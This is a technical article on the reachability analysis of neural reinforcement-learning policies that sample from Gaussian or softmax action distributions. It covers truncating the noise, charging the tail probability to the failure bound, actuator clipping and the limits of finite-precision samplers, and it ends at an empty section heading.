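# Unbounded Gaussian and softmax action distributions in the reachability analysis of neural policies

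## Why unbounded action noise makes reachable sets uninformative

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts on its environment, and a training algorithm adjusts it towards actions that earn more reward. The trained controller is called a policy and is now usually a neural network. Reachability analysis is a family of methods for proving that a controlled system stays safe. These methods start from a set of initial states, compute a set guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach within some number of time steps, and check that this set contains no unsafe states.

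Reachability analysis works well on a neural policy when the network computes a single action for each state. Many trained policies instead compute a probability distribution over actions and sample from it. Under the usual distributions, Gaussian and softmax, every action is possible, so the reachable set, which must contain every possible outcome, contains nearly every state. Every workaround either bounds the actions or computes probabilities instead of sets.

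### The closed loop

Let x be the state of the system and a the action. The dynamics f give the next state, x' = f(x, a). A stochastic policy maps x to a probability distribution and samples a fresh action from it at every step. When the action is a continuous quantity such as a torque or an acceleration, the network typically outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian. When the policy chooses from a finite list, the network outputs one number per action, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, zₘ into probabilities:

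pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, formalize the finite-action case. Their environment is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the policy. The verification problem is to check that, from every initial state, the probability of entering a failure state within a fixed number of steps stays below a threshold. They also give reasons for using a random policy, including partial observability, adversarial environments and the need to break symmetries.

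The support of an action distribution is the smallest closed set of actions that has probability one. For a softmax, it is the set of actions with probability above zero, and for a Gaussian over actions with m components, it is all of ℝᵐ. The sure reachable set consists of all states the closed loop can reach under some sequence of actions in the support, however improbable that sequence is. The failure probability is the probability of entering the unsafe set within a fixed horizon of T time steps. It depends on the starting state, so a safety claim has to use the worst starting state.

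If the sure reachable set does not intersect the unsafe set, the failure probability is zero, but the converse does not hold. The two sets can overlap even when the failure probability is extremely small or exactly zero. For example, if the unsafe set is a single point on the real line, a Gaussian sample can land on it, but does so with probability zero.

### A one-dimensional example

A very small system is enough to compare the methods. Its state is one number, and the action nudges it:

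x' = x + 0.1a

The policy is Gaussian with mean(x) = −x, so on average it pushes the state back towards zero. A network with two hidden units computes this mean exactly, as ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), where ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The standard deviation σ is constant, either 0.2 or 0.5. The state starts in [−0.1, 0.1], the system is unsafe when |x| is at least 1, and the horizon is T = 50. The actuator has limits [−1, 1], but a raw Gaussian sample can fall outside them. The calculations in this section omit these limits because imposing them changes the action distribution.

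Substituting the policy into the dynamics gives x' = 0.9x + 0.1σξ, where ξ is a standard Gaussian random number. Each step shrinks the state by a tenth and adds noise with standard deviation 0.02 when σ = 0.2, or 0.05 when σ = 0.5.

### Action noise as process noise

The same substitution works more generally. Any Gaussian action has the form

a = mean(x) + σ(x)ξ

with fresh standard noise ξ at every step. Suppose the action enters the dynamics linearly, so that f(x, a) = g(x) + Ba for some matrix B. Then

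x' = [g(x) + B·mean(x)] + Bσ(x)ξ

The bracketed expression describes an ordinary control loop with a deterministic neural network in it. The last term has the form of process noise, a random disturbance that pushes the state at every step, as gusts of wind push a drone.

There is a large literature on systems with process noise. *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Liu, Jafarpour and Chen, 2024) treats systems whose dynamics are a deterministic update plus a random term with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Its method computes a reachable set for the system without noise, then enlarges it by a radius that bounds, with high probability, how far the noisy trajectory strays from the noise-free one. The argument holds whether the noise comes from a physical disturbance such as weather or from a random number generator in the code.

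Policy noise has two advantages over weather. First, its distribution is known exactly, whereas an engineer has to estimate the distribution of gusts from data and allow for error in the estimate. This matters because knowing more about the noise can make the reachable sets tighter. *Concentration-Based Probabilistic Reachability for Linear Systems under Multiplicative Uncertainty and Additive Noise* (Moussa, Ito and Ishii, 2026) notes that sets built from the covariance alone are conservative, and reports that bounds using more of the distribution can be less conservative. Second, the designer chooses the noise, and can lower σ, replace the Gaussian with a bounded distribution, or turn the sampling off.

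The correspondence is exact in the example above, where σ is constant, but it has limits. If the action enters the dynamics nonlinearly, the noise does not separate into an additive term. Many policies also output a σ that varies with the state, whereas theorems about process noise often assume that the noise is independent of the state, as Liu and colleagues do in their derivation. For these policies, one has to check that the proof still holds, probably using an upper bound on σ(x).

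### What one step of noise does to the reachable set

In a single step from a fixed state x, the noise ξ can be any vector in ℝᵐ. As long as σ is positive, the action can be too, so the next state can be any point of the form g(x) + Ba. These points make up an affine subspace: the line, plane or whole space that passes through g(x) in the directions of B's columns. This subspace doesn't depend on the size of σ or on the mean, since adding B·mean(x) only moves points around within it.

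When B has as many independent columns as the state has dimensions, the subspace is the entire state space. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a system in which each step only adds Gaussian noise to the state, and they call the worst-case reachable set "often trivial". *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems* (2024) likewise observes that the reachable set of a stochastic system is often unbounded when every possible disturbance is allowed.

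When the action has fewer dimensions than the state, the reachable set needs more than one step to fill the state space. Consider a vehicle with position p, velocity v and action a, where p' = p + 0.1v and v' = v + 0.1a. After one step from a known state, the velocity can be anything, but the position is still fixed. After two steps, both can be anything. For a linear system x' = Ax + Ba with n state dimensions, the directions reachable after t steps are spanned by the columns of B, AB, …, Aᵗ⁻¹B. If the system is controllable, meaning that some sequence of actions can steer it from any state to any other, these directions span the whole space after at most n steps. Engineers normally want controllability, but here it guarantees that the sure reachable set becomes useless within n steps.

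In the one-dimensional example, the sure reachable set after one step is the whole real line. This holds for σ = 0.2 and σ = 0.5, and would also hold for σ = 0.000001 or for a badly trained policy with mean(x) = +x, which drives the state away from zero. A verifier using this set reports a possible failure in every case, so its result gives no information about the policy.

The failure probability separates these cases. From the worst starting point, x = 0.1, the next state is 0.09 + 0.1σξ. To reach 1 in that single step, ξ must be at least 45.5 when σ = 0.2, which has a probability below 10⁻⁴⁵¹. When σ = 0.5 it must be at least 18.2, with a probability below 10⁻⁷³. (Over 50 steps the noise accumulates and the probabilities are much larger; the multi-step figures need the methods of the later sections.)

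No computer samples a true Gaussian. The Box–Muller method, a standard recipe for turning uniform random numbers into Gaussian ones, cannot produce a value beyond about 8.6 standard deviations if its uniform inputs are nonzero multiples of 2⁻⁵³. The sure reachable set of the actual program is therefore bounded, but this doesn't help much. With σ = 0.2, a run of samples near that extreme still carries the state from 0.1 past 1 in eight steps, so the worst-case analysis fails as before.

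Softmax policies have a discrete version of this problem. The exponential function is positive everywhere, so any finite logits give every action a nonzero probability. If there are two actions and their logits differ by 10, the less likely one has a probability of about 0.000045, yet the sure reachable set treats both the same. With three actions and 50 steps, there are about 7 × 10²³ action sequences, all of them possible. The set may still be bounded, because finitely many actions from one starting state lead to finitely many states. But it is the same set as for an agent that chooses actions at random, so it does not depend on the trained weights. It can prove safety only in an environment where no sequence of actions causes harm, and every policy is safe in such an environment, so verification is unnecessary.

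In the process-noise literature, the probabilistic reachable set replaces the sure reachable set. Liu and colleagues define it as a set that contains the state at time t with probability above 1 − δ, for a chosen small δ. Such a set can be bounded even when the noise is not. Each set covers only one time step, but the union bound extends the guarantee to the whole horizon, because the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. In the example, the starting states are safe, so if all 50 sets avoid the unsafe region and each has δ = 0.001, the failure probability is at most 0.05. A smaller δ strengthens this rather weak guarantee but makes the sets larger.

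### Sampling the action or taking the mean

A much simpler approach would be to ignore the noise and verify the deterministic policy that always takes the mean action or, for a softmax, the most probable action. In the example, this policy gives x' = 0.9x. The state shrinks by a tenth at every step, so |x| never exceeds 0.1. This one-line argument proves safety for all time.

The proof is sound, but it concerns a different controller from the one that samples actions. It does not depend on σ, so it holds however large σ is. If σ = 10 and the system starts at x = 0, the next state is a standard Gaussian, and the sampled policy fails on the first step with a probability of about 32%.

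The same thing happens with finite action sets. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives a typical safety property for a robot with an obstacle straight ahead, whose network scores the actions forward, left and right. The property requires that left or right always score higher than forward. This keeps the robot from driving into the obstacle if it takes the top-scoring action. If the scores are logits and the robot samples, forward can still have a probability just under one half, and the robot may sample again at the next step.

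A probabilistic guarantee for the sampled policy also doesn't carry over to the deterministic one. Suppose a policy gives its three actions probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 in every state. Over 50 steps, the sequence that always takes the most probable action has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁴. If only that sequence leads to a crash, the sampled policy crashes with that probability, while the deterministic policy crashes every time. The numbers are contrived, but a policy that relies on randomness to break a symmetry can similarly fail by getting stuck once the randomness is removed.

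Operators should therefore verify the policy that will run in deployment. An operator who trains with sampling but deploys the mean should verify the mean, which removes the problem of unbounded noise. The literature does not always distinguish sampled policies from deterministic ones. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes the network's outputs as a probability distribution over actions, but in the next sentence defines following the policy as choosing the action with the highest probability.

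### What current tools assume

Most verification tools are built for deterministic policies. A survey by Marzari and colleagues defines the policy as a function f from inputs to outputs, and a violation as an input whose output falls in a forbidden set. The outputs may be action probabilities, but none of the survey's definitions includes sampling an action from those probabilities. Most tools in its comparison check one decision at a time, and only three entries analyze several steps. Some methods are labelled "probabilistic", which in the single-step case means that they estimate how likely an unsafe action is when the input is uncertain, for instance because of sensor noise. The survey's open challenges include policies with memory, teams of agents, rare events over long horizons and transformer networks, but not sampled actions.

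*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes verification as proving that a given neural controller's trajectories satisfy a specification from all initial states in some set. According to the survey, the tools that propagate sets through the closed loop depend on highly accurate, deterministic models of the system and have mostly been shown to work on small simulated problems. The probabilistic extensions it discusses place the randomness in the model of the environment. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026), which presents the results of a yearly competition between verification tools, also gives feedforward networks acting as feedback controllers as its typical case.

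In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026) also say that existing closed-loop tools are limited by their inability to handle probabilistic behaviour, and that research on the subject is scarce. Their own method handles random responses from the environment, but assumes the policy picks each action deterministically. For policies that choose at random, they point to Bacci and Parker, who bound each action's probability over a whole region of states to produce an interval Markov decision process, and to Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training*. Both analyse a finite number of steps. Another exception is *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning*, which combines a trained policy with a Markov decision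 process of its environment and passes the result to Storm, an existing model checker.

For Gaussian policies, there is a more direct way to use existing tools. Reachability methods for deterministic systems routinely accept an unknown input if it stays within known bounds. An analyst can therefore apply them to a Gaussian policy by replacing the distribution with a bounded interval of actions and accounting for the probability outside it.

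## Truncating the Gaussian and charging the tails to the failure probability

Almost all of a Gaussian's probability lies within a few standard deviations of the mean. An analyst can therefore prove safety for all noise up to k standard deviations and count anything larger as a failure. This is truncation in the analysis: the deployed policy still samples the full Gaussian, and only the proof ignores the tails. (A truncated-normal policy differs in that the software itself never acts outside the interval.)

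### The procedure

The action is still a = mean(x) + σ(x)ξ, but the noise ξ now has d components, one for each action dimension. Designers usually make the components independent. *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (2025) shows how such a policy splits into one distribution per action dimension, and notes that most policy-gradient algorithms, including PPO, sample from a Gaussian.

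The analysis then runs as follows.

1. Choose k. One standard Gaussian sample lies in [−k, k] with probability erf(k/√2), where erf is the error function. All d components do so with probability erf(k/√2)ᵈ, so the tail mass is δ = 1 − erf(k/√2)ᵈ.
2. Cover the current set of states with abstract states, regions small enough for a network verifier to give useful bounds on the policy's outputs.
3. In each abstract state, bound the mean and σ. In each action dimension, the action set runs from the lowest mean minus k times the largest σ to the highest mean plus k times the largest σ.
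4. Pass each abstract state and its action set through the dynamics. Together, the results contain every next state that the system can reach without a tail event.
5. Repeat for T steps. If no set touches the unsafe set, the failure probability is at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ.

If one of the sets touches the unsafe set, the analysis is inconclusive. The analyst can try smaller abstract states or a smaller k.

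One step of the one-dimensional example shows why it helps to split the initial interval into abstract states. With σ = 0.2 and k = 5.61, kσ is about 1.12. Over the initial interval [−0.1, 0.1], the mean also ranges over [−0.1, 0.1], so the action set is [−1.22, 1.22]. Adding a tenth of it to the state gives [−0.222, 0.222]. This is slightly wider than the exact truncated set, [−0.202, 0.202], because it pairs the state 0.1 with the mean action for −0.1. Splitting the initial interval into ten abstract states gives [−0.204, 0.204], which removes most of the error.

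### Why the bound holds

Let R₀ be the set of initial states and R₁, …, R_T the sets the procedure computes. Let Eₜ be the event that every component of the noise at step t lies in [−k, k].

The noise at each step is drawn independently of the current state and everything that happened earlier, so the events Eₜ are independent and each has probability 1 − δ. The probability that all T events occur is therefore (1 − δ)ᵀ. The proof uses the noise ξ instead of the actions a because each action depends on the state that earlier actions produced, so the actions are not independent.

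Suppose they all occur. The state starts in R₀. If it is in Rₜ, the action lies in the action set of its abstract state, and the next state is in Rₜ₊₁ by construction. By induction, the whole trajectory stays inside the computed sets, which are safe. A failure therefore requires at least one tail event, and

failure probability ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ ≤ Tδ

The argument applies to every initial state, so it bounds the worst-case failure probability, which Bacci and Parker bound for finite action sets. The argument also covers all time steps together. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026), which concerns process noise, likewise requires sets that contain the entire trajectory with high probability.

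The weaker bound Tδ follows from the union bound alone and does not need independence, so it also holds for policies that correlate their noise over time to explore more smoothly. It still holds when the components of a single action are correlated. By Šidák's inequality, if the components are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, the probability that all of them lie in symmetric intervals is at least the product of the separate probabilities. The formula for δ therefore never underestimates the tail mass.

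The same result follows from a comparison of two distributions. The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. Let P be the distribution of the whole noise sequence, G the event that no tail event occurs, and Q the distribution P conditioned on G. For any event A,

Q(A) = P(A and G) / P(G) ≥ P(A and G)

so P(A) exceeds Q(A) by at most the probability of A occurring outside G, which is at most 1 − P(G). The event "not G" attains this value, since Q gives it probability zero. The total-variation distance is therefore exactly 1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ, or just δ for a single step.

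This version is more general than the first proof. If another method shows that the system with conditioned noise fails with probability at most q, the system with full Gaussian noise fails with probability at most q + 1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ. The procedure uses its sets to establish the special case q = 0. Conditioning each step's Gaussian on [−k, k] produces a truncated-normal policy, so the bound also relates the failure probabilities of two real policies.

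### Origins in the analysis of process noise

Tail-mass accounting long predates its possible use on neural policies. Althoff, Stursberg and Buss (2009), in *Safety Assessment for Stochastic Linear Systems using Enclosing Hulls*, used it for continuous-time linear systems under Gaussian process noise whose mean is uncertain. Each way the mean might vary gives a possible probability density for the state. The method computes an "enclosing probabilistic hull", a function at least as large as all of these densities at every point.

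Althoff and colleagues represented the hulls by combining a zonotope with a Gaussian. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, called generators, each multiplied by any number in [−1, 1]. In the combined object, some generators have standard Gaussian multipliers instead. This object, which later authors call a probabilistic zonotope, describes a Gaussian whose mean can lie anywhere in an ordinary zonotope. Restricting the Gaussian multipliers to [−γ, γ] makes it a bounded set with Gaussian mass erf(γ/√2)ⁿ in n dimensions, the same formula as above with γ in place of k.

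Their method adds the probability mass outside this set to the probability of being unsafe. The added term is 1 − erf(γ/√2)²ⁿ, where the exponent is 2n rather than n because the initial state and the accumulated noise each have their own tails. With γ = 3 and n = 5, the term is about 0.027. If the distributions are bounded and fit inside the γ-sets, the term is zero and the method can prove a failure probability of zero.

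Unlike the procedure above, the 2009 method integrates an upper bound on the density over the part of the γ-set that overlaps the unsafe set, so an overlap adds to the bound on the failure probability instead of making the analysis inconclusive. Each bound covers one time interval, and a claim about a whole horizon needs a further step, such as summing the bounds. For 500 time intervals, the computation took 0.72 seconds in 5 dimensions and 29.1 seconds in 100 dimensions on a desktop computer of the time.

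Neural policies break a property that this efficiency depends on. *Trajectory Planning Under Stochastic and Bounded Sensing Uncertainties Using Reachability Analysis* (2020), which models sensor errors with probabilistic zonotopes, notes that linear maps and sums of probabilistic zonotopes are also probabilistic zonotopes, provided the summed Gaussians are independent. Fresh policy noise is independent, but a neural network is not a linear map, and a Gaussian passed through a ReLU is no longer Gaussian. An analyst of a neural policy therefore has to truncate the noise at each step and push a bounded set through the network, which discards the density information.

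Truncation is still used for other kinds of noise. Modares, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes*, study linear systems with unknown matrices and process noise that has both a bounded and a Gaussian part. They truncate the noise at √2·erf⁻¹((1 − δ)^(1/n)) standard deviations, which is the formula for δ solved for k. They prove that their sets contain the true reachable sets through step t with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵗ⁺¹. The proof has the same structure as the one above, and the extra factor accounts for the chance that the system's matrices lie outside the set estimated from data. Much of the paper is about using data to shrink an overly cautious description of the noise, which is unnecessary for policy noise because the network outputs σ.

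*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) is closer to the present problem because its closed loop contains a neural controller. It obtains high-confidence bounds on perception errors by conformal prediction, which takes a quantile of the errors measured on held-out data, and then applies reachability analysis for bounded noise. The noise is in the controller's observations. None of these works covers noise from sampling the action, so the guarantee for Gaussian policies rests on the proof above, not on a published result for such policies.

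### Choosing k

Suppose the operator accepts a failure probability of at most ε. Setting 1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ equal to ε and solving for k gives

k = √2 · erf⁻¹((1 − ε)^(1/(dT)))

The bound k depends on the horizon T and the action dimension d only through their product, because the proof requires all dT separate Gaussian samples to stay within k in absolute value. For small ε, each sample may exceed this bound with probability about ε/(dT).

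| Failure budget ε | T = 50, d = 1 | T = 50, d = 6 | T = 1000, d = 1 | T = 1000, d = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 4.26 | 4.65 | 4.89 | 5.23 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 5.61 | 5.91 | 6.11 | 6.39 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 6.71 | 6.96 | 7.13 | 7.37 |

At a budget of 10⁻⁶, going from 50 samples to 6,000 raises k by only 14%, from 5.61 to 6.39, because Gaussian tails fall so fast that k grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of dT/ε. √(2 ln(dT/ε)) is a safe overestimate of k that needs no special functions. For 50 samples, it gives 5.95 instead of the exact 5.61. Software that computes k exactly should use the complementary error function, because in double precision 1 − erf(k/√2) rounds to zero once k passes about 8.4.

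Three standard deviations are far too few for the truncation. With k = 3 and d = 1, the tail mass is 0.0027 per step, and the bound over 50 steps is 0.126. With six action dimensions, the 50-step bound is 0.56.

A larger k also widens the reachable sets. By how much depends on whether the closed loop damps disturbances or amplifies them. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, derive a simple bound for process noise. If the noise moves the state by at most w in each step, and the dynamics can stretch the distance between two states by at most a factor L, then after t steps the noise has moved the state by at most

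w(1 + L + … + Lᵗ⁻¹)

Reachability methods assume a known bound on the noise so that the reachable set is bounded. Truncating the Gaussian at k standard deviations supplies this bound, and the tail mass is added to the failure probability. In the one-dimensional example, w = 0.1kσ and L = 0.9, so the displacement approaches w/(1 − L) = kσ as the horizon grows. If L is above 1, the displacement grows exponentially with the horizon. In both cases it is proportional to k, so increasing k from 5 to 6 makes it 20% larger, while the tail mass of one sample falls by a factor of about 290.

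An analyst doesn't have to fix the budget in advance. The truncated sets for a smaller k lie inside those for a larger k, at least when the computation is exact, so bisection can find the largest k at which all the sets are safe. This k gives the smallest failure bound the method can prove for the policy.

### Boxes and ellipsoids

The procedure bounds each noise component separately, so the truncated noise fills a box. One can instead bound the length of ξ, keeping all values with ξ₁² + … + ξ_d² ≤ r². The sum of squares follows a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, so r² is its 1 − δ quantile. Scaling by the standard deviations turns this ball into an ellipsoid in action space. The proof is unchanged because it uses only the probability of the truncated set, not its shape.

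Ellipsoids are common in control theory. *Probabilistic Control of Uncertain Linear Systems Using Stochastic Reachability* (Asselborn and Stursberg, 2015) computes ellipsoidal sets that a linear system reaches at a chosen confidence level under Gaussian disturbances. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (2025) includes a confidence ellipsoid among the input sets for a linear system with a small neural controller. This ellipsoid describes uncertainty about the current state, not noise in the action.

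With six action dimensions, a horizon of 1,000 steps and a budget of 10⁻⁶, the tail mass is 10⁻⁹ per step. The box then extends 6.39 standard deviations along each axis, and the ellipsoid 7.30. The ellipsoid is 14% wider along the axes but has only 18% of the box's volume. Most of the difference is in the corners of the box, where all six components are extreme at once. Each corner is 15.6 standard deviations from the centre, where Gaussian noise practically never falls.

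Which shape gives the smaller reachable set depends on how the actuators combine. If only one of them pushes the system towards danger, the box is better, because it limits the push to 6.39 standard deviations, compared with 7.30 for the ellipsoid. If all six push equally in the dangerous direction, the box allows a combined push of 15.6 standard deviations, while the ellipsoid's limit stays at 7.30. With two actuators, the ellipsoid is better once the weaker actuator has about 16% of the stronger one's effect.

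However, the choice may depend on the tool. A tool that accepts only intervals has to enclose the ellipsoid in a box with half-width 7.30, which is worse than starting with the box.

### Noise whose size depends on the state

The tail mass stays the same when σ varies with the state, because it is the probability that ξ leaves [−k, k], which does not depend on σ. However, the action set for each abstract state must cover the noisiest state that region contains, so the largest σ there determines the width for the whole region.

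Networks usually output log σ, which the code exponentiates, so an error in the verifier's upper bound on log σ becomes a multiplicative error in the width. If the bound is too high by 0.5, the noise part of the action set is 65% too wide. Smaller abstract states help, since σ varies less within them and the verifier's bounds are tighter. It also helps to bound mean(x) + kσ(x) as one output, because separate bounds combine the highest mean with the largest σ even if they occur in different states.

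The implementations of soft actor-critic (SAC), another standard training algorithm, in the Spinning Up and Stable-Baselines3 libraries clamp log σ to the interval from −20 to 2, so σ never exceeds e², about 7.4, whatever the weights are. This guarantees a bounded action set, but one too wide to be of much use. With k = 5.61, it extends 41 units on either side of the mean, before the tanh that these implementations then apply. A useful proof needs a tighter bound on σ, computed from the trained network. In the same two libraries, PPO's σ does not depend on the state by default, so it needs no such bound.

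### Spending the budget unevenly

The proof still holds if k varies from step to step. If step t uses kₜ and has tail mass δₜ, the failure probability is at most the sum of the δₜ. An analyst can therefore allow a larger δₜ at steps where a narrow action set matters most, such as when a robot passes through a doorway, and a smaller δₜ elsewhere.

The gain is small, for the same reason that k grows slowly with the horizon. With T = 50, d = 1 and a budget of 10⁻⁶, an even split gives k = 5.61 at each step. If one step receives half the budget, its k falls to 5.03, about 10% less, and k at the other 49 steps rises to 5.73. The state at the doorway also depends on earlier noise. In the one-dimensional example, a disturbance takes 22 steps to shrink to a tenth of its size, so narrowing the action set at one step hardly changes the reachable set. The analyst would have to give extra budget to many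 consecutive steps, which would leave less for each of them.

An uneven split can also make a finite budget cover an infinite horizon. For example, the values δₜ = 6ε/(π²t²) for t = 1, 2, 3, … add up to ε. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and d = 1, kₜ is only about 8.9 after a million steps. But under any such split, kₜ and the action sets grow without bound, because the terms of an infinite series with a finite sum must tend to zero.

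### How loose the bound is

The method counts every tail event as a failure, though most are harmless. In the example with σ = 0.2, a sample of 6 standard deviations is a tail event for k = 5.61, but from x = 0.1 it moves the state only to 0.21. The analysis adds 2 × 10⁻⁸ to the failure probability for a step whose true probability of immediate failure is below 10⁻⁴⁵¹. This overestimate matters little in practice, since a modest increase in k can make it as small as necessary.

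The treatment of noise inside the truncated set adds more conservatism. Reachability analysis is a worst-case method, so the reachable sets include trajectories on which every sample is close to +k. Fifty samples in a row above +5 have a probability of about 10⁻³²⁷, but the sets must still contain the states they lead to. Independent noise mostly cancels out. In a loop that neither damps nor amplifies disturbances, the standard deviation of the accumulated noise grows with the square root of the number of steps, whereas the reachable set grows in proportion to that number. Over 50 steps, this alone makes the set about seven times too wide.

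In the example, with σ = 0.2 and k = 5.61, the radius of the truncated sets approaches kσ = 1.12 and passes the safety limit of 1 within the 50 steps, even though that limit is more than 20 standard deviations of the accumulated noise away. The method therefore cannot prove that the policy meets the 10⁻⁶ failure budget, although the policy meets it easily. Raising k widens the sets, and lowering it adds more tail probability to the failure bound. Methods that split the noise into shells or use concentration bounds address this problem by tracking how probable the noise inside the set is.

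Another way to avoid adding the tails to the failure probability is to check actions while the system runs. *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiong and Jagannathan, 2021) places a shield between the system and a neural policy, which may be stochastic. The shield computes where the sampled action could lead in one step. If that region extends beyond a verified set, the shield substitutes the action of a verified linear controller, so an extreme sample does not have to count as a failure. The guarantee covers the shielded system, not the neural policy alone, and assumes bounded process noise.

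### Long horizons

For a fixed k, the bound 1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ tends to 1 as the horizon grows, even in an environment where no action can do any harm, because it counts every tail event as a failure and one eventually occurs. With k = 5.61 and d = 1, the bound reaches one half after about 35 million steps, or 40 days at ten steps per second.

Many systems do fail eventually, though, whatever method is used to analyze them. Suppose that from every safe state, the probability of entering the unsafe set in the next step is at least some constant c > 0. The probability of staying safe for T steps is then at most (1 − c)ᵀ, which tends to zero. The same argument, applied to blocks of steps, covers systems that need several steps to fail, such as a vehicle whose actions change its velocity when the unsafe set is defined by position.

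Gaussian noise often satisfies this condition when the safe region is bounded. In the example with σ = 0.2, the safest state is x = 0, from which failure requires a sample at least 50 standard deviations from the mean. This gives c ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵⁴⁵, so failure is certain over an infinite horizon, but its probability is negligible over any practical one. A policy can fail to satisfy the condition if σ(x) shrinks to zero near a safe equilibrium, but the clamp on log σ prevents this by keeping σ above about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

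For long operation, a failure rate per step is more informative than a total failure probability. If a safe set contains the initial states and the system cannot leave it in one step without a tail event, one proof covers every horizon, and the failure probability is at most δ per step. In the example with σ = 0.2 and k = 4.9, the interval [−0.98, 0.98] is such a set, and δ is about 10⁻⁶.

### Samplers with finite precision

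Real samplers such as Box–Muller have a largest possible output. For Box–Muller it is √(−2 ln U), where U is the smallest nonzero value of the uniform input, which gives 6.66 with 32-bit uniforms and 9.42 with 64-bit uniforms. An analyst could set k to the sampler's limit. The tail mass would then be exactly zero, and nothing would need to be added to the failure probability.

The objection is partly right. For the 32-bit sampler, k = 6.66 is only 4% larger than the 6.39 that a budget of 10⁻⁶ requires with T = 1000 and d = 6. If the reachable sets remain safe at k = 6.66, the system cannot fail during the steps the analysis covers, and it can never fail if the truncated system cannot leave one of those sets. If the sets become unsafe at a smaller k, as in the example, the analyst still has to add the tail probability to the failure probability.

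The guarantee would also depend on the sampling algorithm, which nobody chose for safety. A sampler that inverts the Gaussian's cumulative distribution function, with uniforms no closer to 0 or 1 than 2⁻⁵², stops at about 8.1 standard deviations. The ziggurat method, another common choice, handles the tail with a separate routine, and a version with 256 layers and 53-bit uniforms can in principle return values up to about 12.2 standard deviations. An update to a numerical library could therefore invalidate the proof without any change to the policy.

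Finite precision also affects the ordinary tail calculation, which assumes an exact Gaussian. In a 32-bit Box–Muller sampler, only the five smallest of about 4.3 billion possible values of U can produce a magnitude above 6.39, so the sampler's tail mass beyond that point only coarsely approximates the Gaussian's. An analysis that claims a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ or less should allow for the difference or use a generator with more bits. If the operator can modify the sampler, it makes more sense to choose the bound deliberately. A limit of 3 standard deviations removes the tails as completely as one of 6.66 and leaves an action set less than half as wide.

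## Clipping actions and sampling from bounded distributions

Physical actuators have limits, such as a motor's maximum torque. A Gaussian policy usually relies on clipping to respect them, which replaces any sampled action outside the limits with the nearest limit. Some designers instead use a distribution that only produces actions within the limits. Both approaches bound the support of the action distribution, which keeps the reachable set from filling the whole state space after a few steps. But if the limits are the same in every state, the sure reachable set still doesn't depend on what the policy has learned.

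### The clipped Gaussian

Let l and u be the lower and upper limits, and let m and σ be the policy's mean and standard deviation in the current state. Between the limits, the clipped action has the same density as the Gaussian. All the probability beyond a limit moves onto the limit itself, which gives two point masses:

P(a = l) = Φ((l − m)/σ)

P(a = u) = 1 − Φ((u − m)/σ)

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, the probability that a standard Gaussian sample is below a given value. Fujita and Maeda (2018), in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, call the result a clipped distribution and note that it can have several peaks even though the Gaussian has one.

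In the one-dimensional example, the policy has mean 0.8 at x = −0.8. With σ = 0.5 and limits [−1, 1], the action is exactly 1 with probability 1 − Φ(0.4) = 0.345 and exactly −1 with probability Φ(−3.6) = 0.00016. The remaining probability of 0.655 is spread between the limits.

Trained policies can put far more of their probability on the limits. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, trained a clipped Gaussian policy with PPO to make a simulated body walk using 80 muscles, each with a command between 0 and 1. On average, 87.89% of the probability was at exactly 0 or 1. The means themselves were outside the interval 82.12% of the time, so high noise was only part of the reason.

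### Why bounded support is not enough

A Gaussian with positive σ gives some probability to every interval of actions between the limits, so the support of the clipped Gaussian is the whole range [l, u] for any m and any positive σ. The sure reachable set is therefore the reachable set of the same system with an arbitrary input within the actuator limits, and it does not depend on the learned mean.

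In the example, an action within [−1, 1] changes the state by at most 0.1. If the state starts in [−0.1, 0.1], the sure reachable set after t steps is [−0.1 − 0.1t, 0.1 + 0.1t], which touches the unsafe set at step 9. This set is the same for σ = 0.2, σ = 0.5 and the badly trained policy with mean(x) = +x. Under the well-trained policy with σ = 0.2, the state can reach 1 at step 9 only if it starts at 0.1 and all nine samples are at or above the upper limit. The probability of this is about 2 × 10⁻¹²⁵.

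Clipping guarantees that the system is safe for the first eight steps, whereas without limits the sure reachable set is the whole real line after one step. If a system damps its own motion strongly enough, the actuator limits alone can guarantee safety for all time, but both guarantees hold for every possible policy.

Other ways of forcing a Gaussian sample into a bounded set have the same effect. *Marginal Policy Gradients* (Eisenach, Yang and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes between the distribution a policy samples from and the effective distribution of the actions the environment receives. The game-playing agents in the paper choose a direction by scaling a Gaussian vector to unit length. The effective distribution is bounded, but its support contains every direction in every state.

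### Truncating before clipping

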